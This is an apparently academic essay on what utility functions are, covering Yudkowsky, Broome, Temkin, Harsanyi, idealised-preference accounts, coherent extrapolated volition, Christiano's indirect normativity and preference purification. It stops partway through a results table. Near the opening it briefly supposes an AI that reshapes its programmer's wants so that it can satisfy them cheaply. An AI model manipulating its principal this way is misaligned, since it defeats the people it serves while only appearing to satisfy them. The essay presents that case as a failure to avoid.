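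In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that "right" can't simply mean "whatever I want". He contrasts an ordinary calculator, which tries to work out 2 + 3, with a device that tries to work out what it will display, so that any number it displays is correct. If "right" meant "whatever I decide", we would be like that device. He also imagines an AI instructed to do what its programmer wants. It could change the programmer so that he strongly wanted something easy to supply, such as iron atoms, and then supply plenty of it. We don't think this would be a good outcome, even though the programmer would get what he wanted. Yudkowsky concludes that we judge outcomes by a fixed question about things like safety and fun, although none of us could state it completely.

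This account requires only that 19 × 103 = 1957 is true whatever anyone thinks, which philosophers call truth-value realism. It doesn't require platonism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many nominalists accept truth-value realism, at least for arithmetic. Yudkowsky sets aside the question of whether an ideal multiplication table exists somewhere outside the universe.

### Apples, pies and biology

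A moral computation would have to connect mathematics with physical facts, and Yudkowsky describes the connection in *Mixed Reference* (2012). Suppose a table has two apples in one pile and three in another. The product of the two numbers is six. This is true partly because of how multiplication works, since there are only five apples on the table. It is also true partly because of what is on the table, since someone could make it false by eating an apple.

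Statements about utility can have the same mixture. "Ruth spent last Saturday in the place with the highest utility" depends on where she went and on which of three numbers is largest. We could not find the numbers by searching the physical world, but the statement is still true or false once we specify the function.

A few days later Yudkowsky applied the idea to fairness. In his example, three people find a pie at the same moment, and one of them wants all of it. He thinks fairness in such a simple case is the procedure of dividing equally, which gives each person a third. If the greedy one calls getting everything "fair", he is talking about something else, and that procedure still gives each person a third. Yudkowsky also argues that rightness in general is a matter of logic, because we can't imagine any physical change, even to a stone tablet of moral laws, that would make it right to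 kill babies.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, agreed about the pie but not about rightness in general. Logic needs axioms to start from. Yudkowsky had said his moral function would rank life and consciousness above paperclips, and Pigliucci objected that neither logic nor physics justifies starting there. He thinks biology does, because morality makes sense only for beings with certain needs, such as conscious social animals.

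In the comments, a reader defended Yudkowsky by suggesting that biology explains why people care about this computation and not one that favours paperclips. Pigliucci replied that Yudkowsky would then have to give up the claim that morality is logic all the way down. Yudkowsky and Pigliucci may be closer than they seem, since both need facts about people to explain why people reason from the starting points they do. But if human nature had been different, Yudkowsky's account implies that we would have asked another question, and the answer to the present one would be unchanged. Pigliucci thinks human nature supplies the axioms of morality, so on his view morality itself would have been different.

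### Which computation a person means

The philosopher Richard Chappell had raised a more basic problem in 2008, and Yudkowsky quotes an early form of it in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008). When Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't, they disagree. But if Bob is only describing his own moral norms, Sally has nothing to deny, because abortion may well violate them.

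Yudkowsky answers that Bob's morality is a procedure, not a list of his opinions, so Bob can be wrong about its output. Bob might have false beliefs about what a fetus experiences, or might never have heard an important argument. A religious upbringing might still influence him even though he no longer thinks it should. Bob and Sally disagree if they are asking the same question and at least one of them is wrong about the answer. By contrast, a machine built to maximise paperclips and one built to maximise pencils don't disagree about anything, because each is following its own procedure.

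Chappell replied in the comments that people can disagree even if no argument would ever persuade one of them, and he asked which facts about Bob define Bob's morality. Under the next essay he asked more generally what would determine, when Bob and Sally reach different answers, whether they are following different procedures or following the same one and Bob has made a mistake.

Yudkowsky comes closest to an answer in the essay about the two calculators, where he says that the question is in the calculator's transistors, even if the calculator can't print it out, and that a person's moral question is similarly in the workings of her brain. Another commenter gave Chappell much the same answer, that a person means whatever computation her brain performs when she thinks about what she should do. Chappell responded that this only moves the problem back a step, because we can describe the same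 brain as performing many different computations, depending on which details we leave out and what we count as a malfunction.

The calculator that displays 1,959 illustrates his point. We can say that it is multiplying and has made a mistake, or that it is correctly computing some other function. We choose the first description because people built the calculator to multiply, but nobody built Bob to answer a moral question. As another commenter observed, natural selection "designed" people only to make more copies of their genes.

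One reader suggested testing whether Bob has miscalculated or is following a different procedure by showing him his supposed mistake. He will correct it if he has miscalculated, but not if he is following a different procedure. Chappell answered that the result might depend on the order in which Bob hears the arguments. One order might lead him to condemn abortion permanently, and another to accept it permanently. Neither verdict would then be the output of the morality he started with. Chappell also worried that nobody could be stubbornly wrong on this test, since a person who never changes her mind would count as following her own procedure perfectly.

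Chappell's objection is strong against the claim that every moral question has an answer for every person, but weaker against the claim that many do. If every reasonable description of Bob's brain and every order of arguments leads to the same verdict, it doesn't matter which description or order we choose. Yudkowsky similarly allows for two people whose procedures differ so slightly that they give the same answer. Chappell suspects that the order of arguments often matters, but the 2008 exchange contains no evidence to settle how often.

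### Every function has its reverse

Even if we knew which utility function was Ruth's, its existence as an abstract object wouldn't set it apart from the others. Her three days can be ranked in thirteen ways if ties are allowed, and a utility function exists for each of these rankings, including the reverse of hers.

The existence of a utility function doesn't help settle what Ruth should do. If it gave her a reason to choose whatever the function ranks highest, she would have a reason to go to the beach because of the original function, a reason to stay at home because of its reverse, and a reason to go to the museum because of others. These reasons would be equally strong, since all the functions exist in the same way. Someone who finds the notebook with the reversed numbers in the drawer therefore learns nothing about how Ruth should spend her Saturday. The same holds for morality, since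 a function that ranks worlds by how many paperclips they contain exists just as much as one that ranks them by how well people's lives go.

Mathematical facts can give people reasons, but the reasons depend on the question a person is trying to answer, and that question doesn't come from mathematics. The fact that 19 × 103 = 1,957 is a reason to write down 1,957 if you are counting 19 groups of 103 pebbles, but not if you are choosing between the beach and the museum.

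Yudkowsky accepts most of this. He says that minds could follow any coherent utility function, and that logical facts affect the world only where something computes them. But he denies that this makes our own standards arbitrary. Calling a standard "arbitrary" or "justified" means judging it by some standard, and by ours it is justified to care about life and arbitrary to care about paperclips. This argument may reassure someone who shares those standards, but it gives the paperclip machine no reason to change, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it would.

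A platonist's best reply is that existence was never supposed to give a function authority. Every four-digit number exists, and the bank's records determine which one is the PIN of Ruth's bank card. Once the records have picked out that number, there is a fact about whether it is divisible by 19, even if nobody has checked. Similarly, once something has picked out Ruth's function, there is a fact about whether her friend's lottery scores higher than the museum, even before anyone does the sum. If something also picks out a single moral computation, everyone alive could be wrong about its output.

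The reply is correct, but it shows that platonism adds little. A nominalist can say that the lottery scores higher according to set theory, and will predict the same choice. Whatever picks out the function also matters more to Ruth than the function does. If her preferences pick it out, any reason she has to go to the beach comes from those preferences or from whatever makes the beach worth preferring. She would have that reason even if there were no sets.

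## The view that utility measures what is better, whoever prefers it

Suppose the sea is polluted on Saturday and nobody has noticed. Ruth still prefers the beach, but swimming there would make her ill for a week, so the museum or staying at home would be better for her. There is then a ranking of her options that is nobody's preference, with the museum first, home second and the beach last. The function "museum 1, home 0.8, beach 0" represents this ranking if staying home is exactly as good for her as an 80 per cent chance of the museum and a 20 per cent chance of the beach.

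On this view, a utility function represents a betterness relation, which can rank outcomes either for a particular person or overall. Thomas Hurka, in *Value Theory* (2014), points out that events can be good or evil even if nobody chose them or could have prevented them, as with the pain of an unforeseeable accident. A function can therefore represent betterness without any mind encoding it and without summarising anyone's preferences, as long as there are facts about what is better and those facts have the right structure.

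### Broome's programme

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof would still work if ≽ stood for something other than preference. In *Weighing goods*, Broome (1991) reads L ≽ M as "L is at least as good as M", argues that this relation satisfies the axioms, and obtains a function from the theorem. He allows that a person's preferences may determine what is good for her, but doesn't assume it.

Broome finds, in a chapter of the book, *The Coherence of Good* (1991), that we can't fully establish the axioms for betterness by showing that rational preferences satisfy them and then identifying betterness with what a rational person would prefer. The philosopher David McCarthy gives one reason in *Probability in Ethics*: even if David Hume was right that it isn't irrational to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of your finger, the destruction wouldn't be better. McCarthy recommends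 applying the arguments for the axioms directly to betterness.

The money pump shows how someone with circular preferences can lose money, which has no bearing on what is better. Broome argues instead that transitivity is part of the logic of comparatives. If one tower is taller than a second, and the second is taller than a third, the first must be taller than the third. He thinks the same is true of any property, including goodness.

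The argument for independence hardly changes, since a part that two lotteries share can't make either one better than the other. The example of the $10 bill across the street again supports continuity, because fetching it seems better for a person despite the small risk of death. Completeness is the hardest to defend, because a day at the museum and a day at the beach are good in different ways and may not be comparable as the heights of two towers are.

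A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function has no natural zero, so it would leave something out if goodness had one. Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, argues that goodness has none. Width has a natural zero, since "an electron has no width" means more than that nothing is narrower. But "it's a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means only that forgetting it would have been worse, and calling a life worth living may mean that it is better for the person to go on living than to die now. Broome concludes that if you knew which things were better than which, you would know everything about goodness.

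### When betterness breaks the axioms

Larry Temkin has argued that betterness may not be transitive. A pain slightly milder than torture that lasts four years seems worse than two years of torture, and a slightly milder pain that lasts eight years seems worse still. If we continue, we eventually reach a mild ache that lasts for an immense time. By transitivity, the ache must be worse than the torture, but Temkin thinks the torture is worse however long the ache lasts. If all these judgements are correct, betterness is cyclic and no utility function represents it.

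Defenders of transitivity have to reject one of the judgements. After twenty doublings the two years have become more than two million, and probably no one can imagine two million years of aching well enough to compare it with torture. This is some reason to distrust the last comparison, although most people find it obvious.

Temkin also suggests that how good an outcome is may depend on what we compare it with. Duration might matter a great deal when we compare two similar pains, but hardly at all when we compare torture with an ache. "Better" would then be less like "taller" and more like "usually beats", which can be circular among three tennis players, and Broome's argument from comparatives wouldn't apply. But circles wouldn't be inevitable, because if goodness is relative to a set of options, each set can have its own transitive ranking and its own utility function. There would be no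 single function for all outcomes, and we would need a new account of how goodness guides choice.

*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) uses groups of utility functions to give a kind of representation even to a circular relation, if the relation satisfies independence and counts every lottery as at least as good as itself. The idea resembles the three friends' vote on Saturday's trip, in which the beach beat the museum because two of the three ranked it higher. Such a representation can reproduce a circle, but it doesn't measure how good anything is.

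Joseph Raz objects to completeness. Suppose a career as a lawyer is neither better nor worse than one as a clarinettist. A small pay rise would probably not make the legal career better than the musical one, so, as with Ruth's incomplete preferences, the two careers aren't equally good. Raz concludes that they are incomparable. Ruth Chang thinks that such options are comparable but "on a par", which is different from being equally good. She imagines a bad painter who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and improves him in small steps until he is as creative as Michelangelo. She argues that no small step could make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, although neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative.

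McCarthy notes that hard comparisons give rise to step-by-step puzzles of this kind, which are typical of vague words such as "bald". So the problem may be that "better" is vague. In all three cases a set of utility functions can represent the relation, as it can for incomplete preferences. If "better" is vague, each function corresponds to one way of making it precise. The set doesn't show whether Raz or Chang is right, because its functions rank the two careers differently in either case.

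Continuity fails if some goods outrank any amount of others. The philosopher W. D. Ross, for example, thought that no amount of pleasure is worth as much as any amount of virtue. Continuity also fails for the leximin ranking, which compares two outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is, and moves on to the second worst-off only if there is a tie. It ranks wellbeing of 4 for each of two people above 3 for one and 9 for the other, and ranks 3 and 9 above 3 and 5. Broome points out that no real-valued function represents leximin.

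Lists of expected utilities still work in such cases, as they do for preferences. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) presents Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that finite lists can represent a ranking of lotteries if and only if the ranking is complete, transitive and independent. One entry is enough exactly when the ranking is also continuous.

McCarthy warns against treating continuity as a mere technicality. Reasonable people disagree about whether it is ever worth giving up a very good life for a gamble that will almost certainly bring a slightly better one but might bring years of slavery. But lexical rankings also have implausible consequences. If Ross was right, and a day at the museum had a one-in-a-billion better chance of improving Ruth's character, no amount of pleasure could make the beach better. Almost any choice might affect someone's character slightly, so pleasure would hardly ever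 matter.

Betterness can also lack both completeness and continuity. In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) describe someone who values fame, love and money. With their fractions scaled up to whole numbers, a unit of fame scores 2 on one scale and 1 on another, and a unit of love scores 1 and 2. Neither is better, since each scores higher on one scale. But two units of fame, which score 4 and 2, are better than one of love. Money counts only when options tie on both scales. The example concerns preferences, but betterness could have the same structure. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas show that every transitive ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence has a function of this general kind, although its values may be infinite lists instead of single numbers.

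### Whether the numbers measure amounts of good

If betterness satisfies all the axioms, the numbers may measure how much good each outcome contains, or they may only put lotteries in the right order. This question became important because John Harsanyi used his 1955 theorem to defend utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing.

Suppose Ruth and her neighbour Ana can each have a wellbeing of 0, 4 or 16 on some scale, and that for each of them a certain 4 is exactly as good as an even chance of 16 or 0. A fair coin toss that gives one of them 16 and the other 0 is then as good for each woman as a certain 4. Harsanyi assumed that options equally good for everyone are equally good overall, so the toss is as good overall as giving both women 4. If it doesn't matter which woman gets 16, the two results of the toss are equally good, and by independence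 the toss is as good as either. Giving Ruth 16 and Ana 0 is therefore exactly as good as giving them 4 each.

The square roots of the wellbeing levels are 0, 2 and 4. These are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities for each woman, and they add up to 4 in both cases. Harsanyi proved more generally that if betterness for each person and betterness overall both satisfy the axioms, and whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody is better overall, then some utility function for overall betterness is a sum of individual utility functions.

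Peter Diamond objected to this use of independence in 1967. The toss gives Ana a chance that she doesn't have if we give Ruth the 16, so the toss may be better than either of its results. A defender can answer that losing a fair toss is a different outcome from never having had a chance. The same kind of answer looked suspicious in the Allais case, but it is more reasonable here because unfair treatment plausibly makes an outcome worse.

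Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that Harsanyi's result supports utilitarianism only if 0, 2 and 4 are the true amounts of wellbeing. On the original scale, wellbeing adds up to 16 when Ruth gets everything and only 8 when the women share, so a utilitarian who used that scale would deny that the outcomes are equally good. The philosopher Hilary Greaves quotes Sen's exchange with Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Sen called the von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers V-values and wrote that "there is no obligation to talk about V-values only" when discussing welfare. Harsanyi dismissed the proposal as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

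Broome thinks Harsanyi was misled by the word "utility", but he offers a better argument on Harsanyi's behalf. Suppose the museum for certain is better for Ruth than an even chance of a clean beach or home. The possible loss then counts for more than the possible gain, perhaps because more good would be lost than gained. This alone is weak evidence that utilities measure amounts of good, because risk itself might be bad. But by Harsanyi's theorem, the same utilities also determine how much one person's loss counts against another person's gain, which makes it more plausible that they measure amounts of good. Prioritarians, who think benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, need another account of what those amounts are.

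Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, suggesting that "well-being" had no precise meaning as an amount before decision theory, so Sen and Weymark's question may have had no answer. She compares the word to "mass". Newtonian physicists thought that an object's mass was independent of its speed and also equal to its momentum divided by its velocity. In special relativity, rest mass has the first feature and relativistic mass has the second, but no quantity has both. Hartry Field argued that there is no fact about which of them the Newtonians meant. A modern physicist who defines "mass" as rest mass is making an imprecise word precise. In Greaves's view, Harsanyi did the same for "well-being".

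She accepts that people already made claims about amounts, such as that $100 usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. But more than one scale fits such claims. One proposal is to count the smallest noticeable steps in happiness between two outcomes. McCarthy objects with the example of a wine connoisseur who can distinguish a vast number of wines. On this proposal, the step from the second-best wine to the best equals the step from the roughest house wine to the next one up, though the connoisseur may think only the first step is worth a large risk. Greaves likewise argues that von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers must reflect how much a difference matters, because they come from judgements about which risks are worth taking. She tentatively concludes that "well-being" was either indeterminate or already referred to a scale that agrees with those numbers.

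If the word was indeterminate, Harsanyi made no mistake, but his choice of scale didn't refute anyone either. A prioritarian could choose the scale of 0, 4 and 16 and still agree that the two outcomes are equally good. McCarthy thinks it matters little whether we call Harsanyi's conclusion utilitarianism, since the ranking is the same. On Greaves's account, the utility function may therefore create a precise notion of how much better one outcome is than another, where none existed before.

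### Whether anything is better

If we reversed the betterness relation, so that misery ranked above happiness, the reversed ranking would still satisfy all four axioms. So we can't tell from the axioms which ranking is the betterness relation, or whether such a relation exists.

Some philosophers doubt that an outcome can simply be better than another. Peter Geach argued in 1956 that "good" needs a noun to complete it. A good knife is good as a knife, and there is no further question of whether it is simply good. Philippa Foot and Judith Thomson developed similar doubts, and Turp (2016), in *Goodness*, notes that there is little consensus about what makes claims about goodness true. McCarthy answers that we can treat talk of betterness as a harmless way of organising ethical theories. That may be enough for comparing theories, but a utility function can measure what is better only if some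 things really are better than others. The doubts also count less against claims about what is better for Ruth than against claims about what is better overall.

Anti-realists deny that there are objective facts about value. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that ordinary moral claims presuppose objective values and that no such values exist. If he was right, every utility function still exists in whatever sense mathematical objects do, but none represents what is objectively better. Realists can reply that we are less certain of any philosophical argument against values than we are that a week of illness is worse than a day in a museum. Mackie's followers will say that our certainty about the illness only shows how strongly we feel.

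Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard hold that calling something better expresses an attitude towards it. They can accept the axioms as standards for coherent attitudes. They can also say that the pain of an accident would be bad even if nobody disapproved of it, since this expresses their own attitude to such a case. But a function that fits their judgements describes a pattern in attitudes, much as constructivists say that Ruth's utility function describes a pattern in her preferences.

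Other anti-realists accept that some days are better for Ruth than others but think this depends on what she would want under the right conditions. They can say that the museum is better for her on Saturday, even though she prefers the beach, because she would choose the museum if she knew about the water.

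## The view that a person's utility function belongs to an idealised version of that person

Ruth prefers the beach on Saturday because of a false belief, and she would stop preferring it if she knew about the pollution. Some of her preferences may also conflict. Savage found such a conflict in his own preferences. When he first considered Allais's lotteries, he had the usual pair of preferences, which violated his Sure Thing Principle. He then thought the lotteries through again, reversed one preference and wrote that he had corrected an error.

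Some philosophers and economists think we can extend this kind of correction to all of Ruth's preferences. Suppose she knew the relevant facts, reasoned without mistakes and removed every conflict she found. Her preferences would then satisfy the axioms, and by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem a utility function would represent them. Nobody has that function in mind, since the real Ruth hasn't made the corrections and the idealised Ruth doesn't exist. But if there is a fact about what Ruth would prefer after correction, there is also a fact about which functions fit those preferences.

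The theorem supports only the last step of this argument. Information alone doesn't make people consistent, because someone can know everything about Allais's hundred tickets and still prefer B to A and C to D. The idealised Ruth will satisfy the axioms only if consistency is one of the corrections, or if good reasoning leads to it. The corrections also have to lead to a single set of preferences, although people can usually remove a conflict in more than one way.

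### What different accounts correct

Harsanyi needed an account of this kind for his utilitarianism, because he didn't want to count preferences that people have only because they are mistaken. In 1977 he defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and was in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Preferences based on envy or sadism could still meet these conditions, so he excluded them separately when he added up people's utilities.

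A fully informed Ruth might want different things for herself than the real Ruth needs. She would already know every exhibit in the museum and might be bored there. In 1986 Peter Railton avoided this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser who considers what she would want her actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who feels ill and longs for milk, which would make him worse. An informed Lonnie wouldn't be thirsty, but he would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids.

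David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By valuing something he meant wanting to want it, so an addict who wishes he had no craving for a drug doesn't value the drug. Lewis's conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as possible. Michael Smith set much stricter conditions in *The Moral Problem* (1994). His fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and has also made her desires as coherent and unified as possible, which may mean gaining some desires and losing others.

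| Account | What it corrects | What it leaves alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harsanyi | Ignorance, careless reasoning, unsuitable states of mind | Basic tastes, including malicious ones |
| Railton | Ignorance, lack of vividness, mistakes about means | Basic aims, unless vivid information changes them |
| Lewis | Failures of imagination | Conflicts between the things a person values |
| Smith | False beliefs, failures of imagination, incoherent desires | Nothing that coherence might require her to change |

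Lewis's conditions correct the least, and Ruth could meet them without having a utility function. She could imagine the beach, the museum and home perfectly and still prefer the beach to the museum, the museum to home, and home to the beach. Smith's conditions are the most likely to produce consistent preferences, but he also expected all fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. If he was right, the function would be Ruth's only because the circumstances are hers. Harsanyi thought of the axioms as part of rationality, so his idealised Ruth satisfies them, but he still had to show that there is only one way she could satisfy them.

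### Coherent extrapolated volition

These accounts give little detail about how to carry out the correction. Yudkowsky (2004) tried to be more explicit in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, because he wanted to give the result to a superintelligent AI as its goal. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

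In harder cases we need a procedure that takes a description of Fred's mind and whatever else we know, and works out what an altered Fred would want. Calling this procedure an extrapolation of Fred's volition doesn't make it one because, as Yudkowsky points out, we could give the same name to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

The procedure changes people in four ways: they know more, think faster, are more like the people they wish they were, and have grown up further together. The third change does more than correct factual mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. Fred actually hates Steve and has made up the justification, but he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. Fred would be horrified by the decision if his hatred faded, so Yudkowsky excludes it from Fred's volition. The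 fourth change is included because people normally develop their values with others, not alone.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an online encyclopedia article, applies the idea to one person. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, and thinks her motive is kindness, might change her mind if she saw how bitter she felt towards people who wear them.

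Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to go wrong in three ways, and named a measure for each. Spread is high when a person could end up wanting any of several things. Muddle is high when her wishes are self-defeating, as when she won't want a banana if she gets one but will complain if she doesn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now, ranging from a result she would readily agree with to one she would find incomprehensible.

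The AI is supposed to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity can outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, so this isn't a majority vote. Preventing something takes less agreement than steering the world towards a particular future. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop rather than guess.

Yudkowsky therefore didn't assume that extrapolation would yield a complete ranking. Where people's wishes diverge, a set of utility functions would describe the result better than a single one. Weighing the 10 per cent against the 60 also requires comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities don't allow this comparison, so the procedure needs a further rule, which Yudkowsky didn't supply.

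### A deliberation that nobody runs

Nick Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity. We specify a process for working out what is valuable, instead of writing it down directly. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the simplest version, in which the utility of a possible world is how good the writer would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. This defines a function only if we know what the process is.

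Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a definition mathematically exact. The construction has four steps.

1. Describe one particular person's mind in mathematical terms, in enough detail to determine how she would respond to any situation. The description can't just refer to "Ruth", because the whole definition has to be a piece of mathematics.
2. Specify a hypothetical setting in which this person has an immensely powerful computer and as much time as she needs. She can use the computer to test ideas, or to consult copies of herself and other simulated people.
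3. Let her deliberate about what is valuable and eventually return an answer. The answer might be a rule for scoring worlds. It might also be a single number, if she uses the computer to model the real world, including the AI, and works out the score herself.
4. Define utility as whatever she returns, and tell the AI to make its expected value as high as possible.

Of the proposals for a utility function that no mind represents, this is the most literal. The definition amounts to a program that would output the utility if someone ran it for long enough. Nobody has to run it, because the AI only has to reason about the likely output, just as Ruth's friend can predict that she would refuse a polluted beach without putting her through the experience. Anyone who thinks there is a fact about how many steps an enormous Goodstein sequence takes to reach zero can also think there is a fact about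 what the deliberation would output.

Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think it was an adequate way to control AI. He later described two weaknesses. An AI that could gain power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and people in such a strange setting might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. He then tried to define utility through the judgements of people living in the real world, who could delegate decisions to later and wiser people.

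The steps also involve many choices. A different person, a slower computer or another first question might lead to a different output, and each version would define a utility function just as exactly. The construction shows that a utility function can be well defined without any mind holding it, but anyone who calls it Ruth's has to explain why these steps are the right ones for her.

### Whether one adviser could know enough

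Railton's adviser has to know vividly what each possible life would be like. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single person could. Part of the experience of growing up in an Amish community, for example, is knowing little about the alternatives. An adviser who has already lived in many other ways can't have that experience. If she tries the Amish life first, her memory of it will affect how she experiences the later ones. She could lose her memory after each life and recover it all at the end, but Sobel doubted that she could then compare the lives fairly, since she would have judged each one from a different point of view.

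Connie Rosati added in 1995 that people differ in what they are able to appreciate. To know what every life would be like for her, the adviser would need personality traits that can't exist together in one person. If she could combine them, she would be so unlike Ruth that Ruth might reasonably ask why the adviser's opinion should count.

Defenders can reply that the adviser needs only the information that would affect her advice. She can recommend the museum over polluted water without spending a lifetime among the Amish. They can add that we often learn enough from other people's reports to compare experiences we haven't had. I see no reason to reject these replies for choices like Ruth's Saturday, but a utility function for whole lives must also rank the outcomes that gave rise to the objection.

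### Why idealise at all

David Enoch asked in 2005 what justifies the corrections. We have good reason to trust someone with a working watch and good eyesight about the time, because these help her find out what it is. But on the idealising view, only the attitudes of Ruth's idealised self make an outcome valuable for Ruth, so the ideal conditions can't be justified as a way to help that self find an independent truth. Enoch suspected that philosophers add these conditions only because actual desires give embarrassing answers.

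Subjectivists, who think a person's good depends on her own attitudes, can reply that people can be wrong about the things they desire. Ruth wants a pleasant swim and believes that the beach offers one. Telling her about the pollution leaves that desire unchanged and shows her which option satisfies it. This justifies correcting factual mistakes, but it is less clear that it justifies making her more imaginative, less envious or more coherent. The philosopher Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked how different its roles in a subjectivist theory can be. He thinks subjectivism does require idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

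### When the order of reflection matters

Chappell worries that the order in which Bob hears the arguments might determine his view of abortion, and this worry applies to every account of this kind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed it in 2021 by imagining a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may regard it as brainwashing, although she would call it an insight if she read it. Whether her idealised self is an egoist then depends on whether idealisation includes reading the novel, and perhaps on what she reads first.

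Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right procedure for idealising a person. The first is to find a procedure that is best for everyone, and the most promising candidate is giving people full information. But a being with full information would need a mind so large that its wishes might make no sense to us, and having full information doesn't determine how to weigh one basic value against another. The second is to use the procedure that the person herself favours, but her views about procedures may conflict too, and it is unclear why they should overrule her other wishes. The third is to use the procedure that her idealised self would favour. This is circular, because the procedure would be judged by the self it produces, and someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

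One reply is that all reasonable procedures may converge, and another is to accept some disagreement between them. Carlsmith accepts that hardly any plausible version of himself would devote his life to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if those versions disagree about much else. Suppose the museum's utility for Ruth after reflection would be 0.6 if she first read a book about the sea, and 0.9 if she first read one about painting. The idealised Ruth then has a set of utility functions, like someone with incomplete preferences, and this set does not settle whether she would accept her friend's lottery.

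Carlsmith concludes that reflection partly creates values. On his view, Ruth can reject the values of an idealised self even if every procedure leads to them, because what she would want under other conditions is only one more fact for her to respond to. This challenges the idealised function's authority more than its existence, because if all the procedures agreed, a function would still fit the result.

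### Purified preferences

Economists have a practical use for idealised preferences. They usually measure people's welfare by how well their preferences are satisfied, which is difficult if the preferences are inconsistent. Many behavioural economists therefore treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen without them. Hausman calls this preference purification.

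Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a method that Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed in 2001. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, who once answered a survey about medical risks inconsistently. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, removes the distortion of probabilities and the extra weight on losses, and uses the remaining utility function to choose the treatment with the highest expected utility. Suppose Ruth is indifferent between the museum and the 70 per cent lottery, and gives a 70 per cent chance a weight of only 0.55. Her purified function would rank the lottery above the museum, by 0.7 to 0.55. This is a correction only if the weight was an error and not a sign of how much she minds risk.

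It is often not obvious which choice was the error. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at $3.12 (the median), while students who had just received the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show that either price is the right one. In another experiment, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, but this doesn't show that they really preferred a healthy one.

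Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an inner rational agent, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. They ask us to imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to take a cream cake if it is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner might be too. He knows everything about the cake and can resist it if he wants to, but none of this determines how much he should want it. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, as when people pay more than they need to for the same electricity, but those choices can be compared with an objective ranking of the prices.

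Hausman replied that the criticism conflated three complaints: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that governments should help people to choose instead of satisfying such preferences. He questioned all three and distinguished his own position from that of the economists being criticised. He holds in his book that even informed and rational preferences are only evidence of what is good for a person. An economist who uses them this way needs reasons to distrust some choices, such as overconfidence or addiction, but not a complete set of hidden preferences. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante and colleagues accepted that he didn't fully share the economists' approach but maintained that his reply still relied on an inner rational agent.

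Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends preference purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. If purified preferences are those that structural rationality requires, they are a standard for Joe to meet and don't have to come from a flawless reasoner hidden inside him. This raises the question of whether people like Joe accept that standard.

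### People who endorse the axioms and break them

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. For each of six rules of choice, including transitivity and independence, participants first decided whether to have the rule applied to a choice or to choose for themselves. Someone who had picked lottery A over B and B over C, for instance, could have transitivity applied and get A over C. These decisions could affect their pay. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, so participants had to judge the rules in general. Each rule also had an opposite, such as one that would give C over A, to catch people who would agree to anything.

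Participants adopted the six rules about 85 per cent of the time and their opposites about 10 per cent. They then made 33 choices between lotteries that the experimenters had selected to provoke violations. People who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't. Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their own choices, and could change the rule, the choices, both or neither.

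A later online experiment with 500 people tested only independence and its opposite. The table shows what people did about the conflicts, in per cent.

| Rule | Kept the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six, laboratory | 37 | 13 | 47 | 3 |
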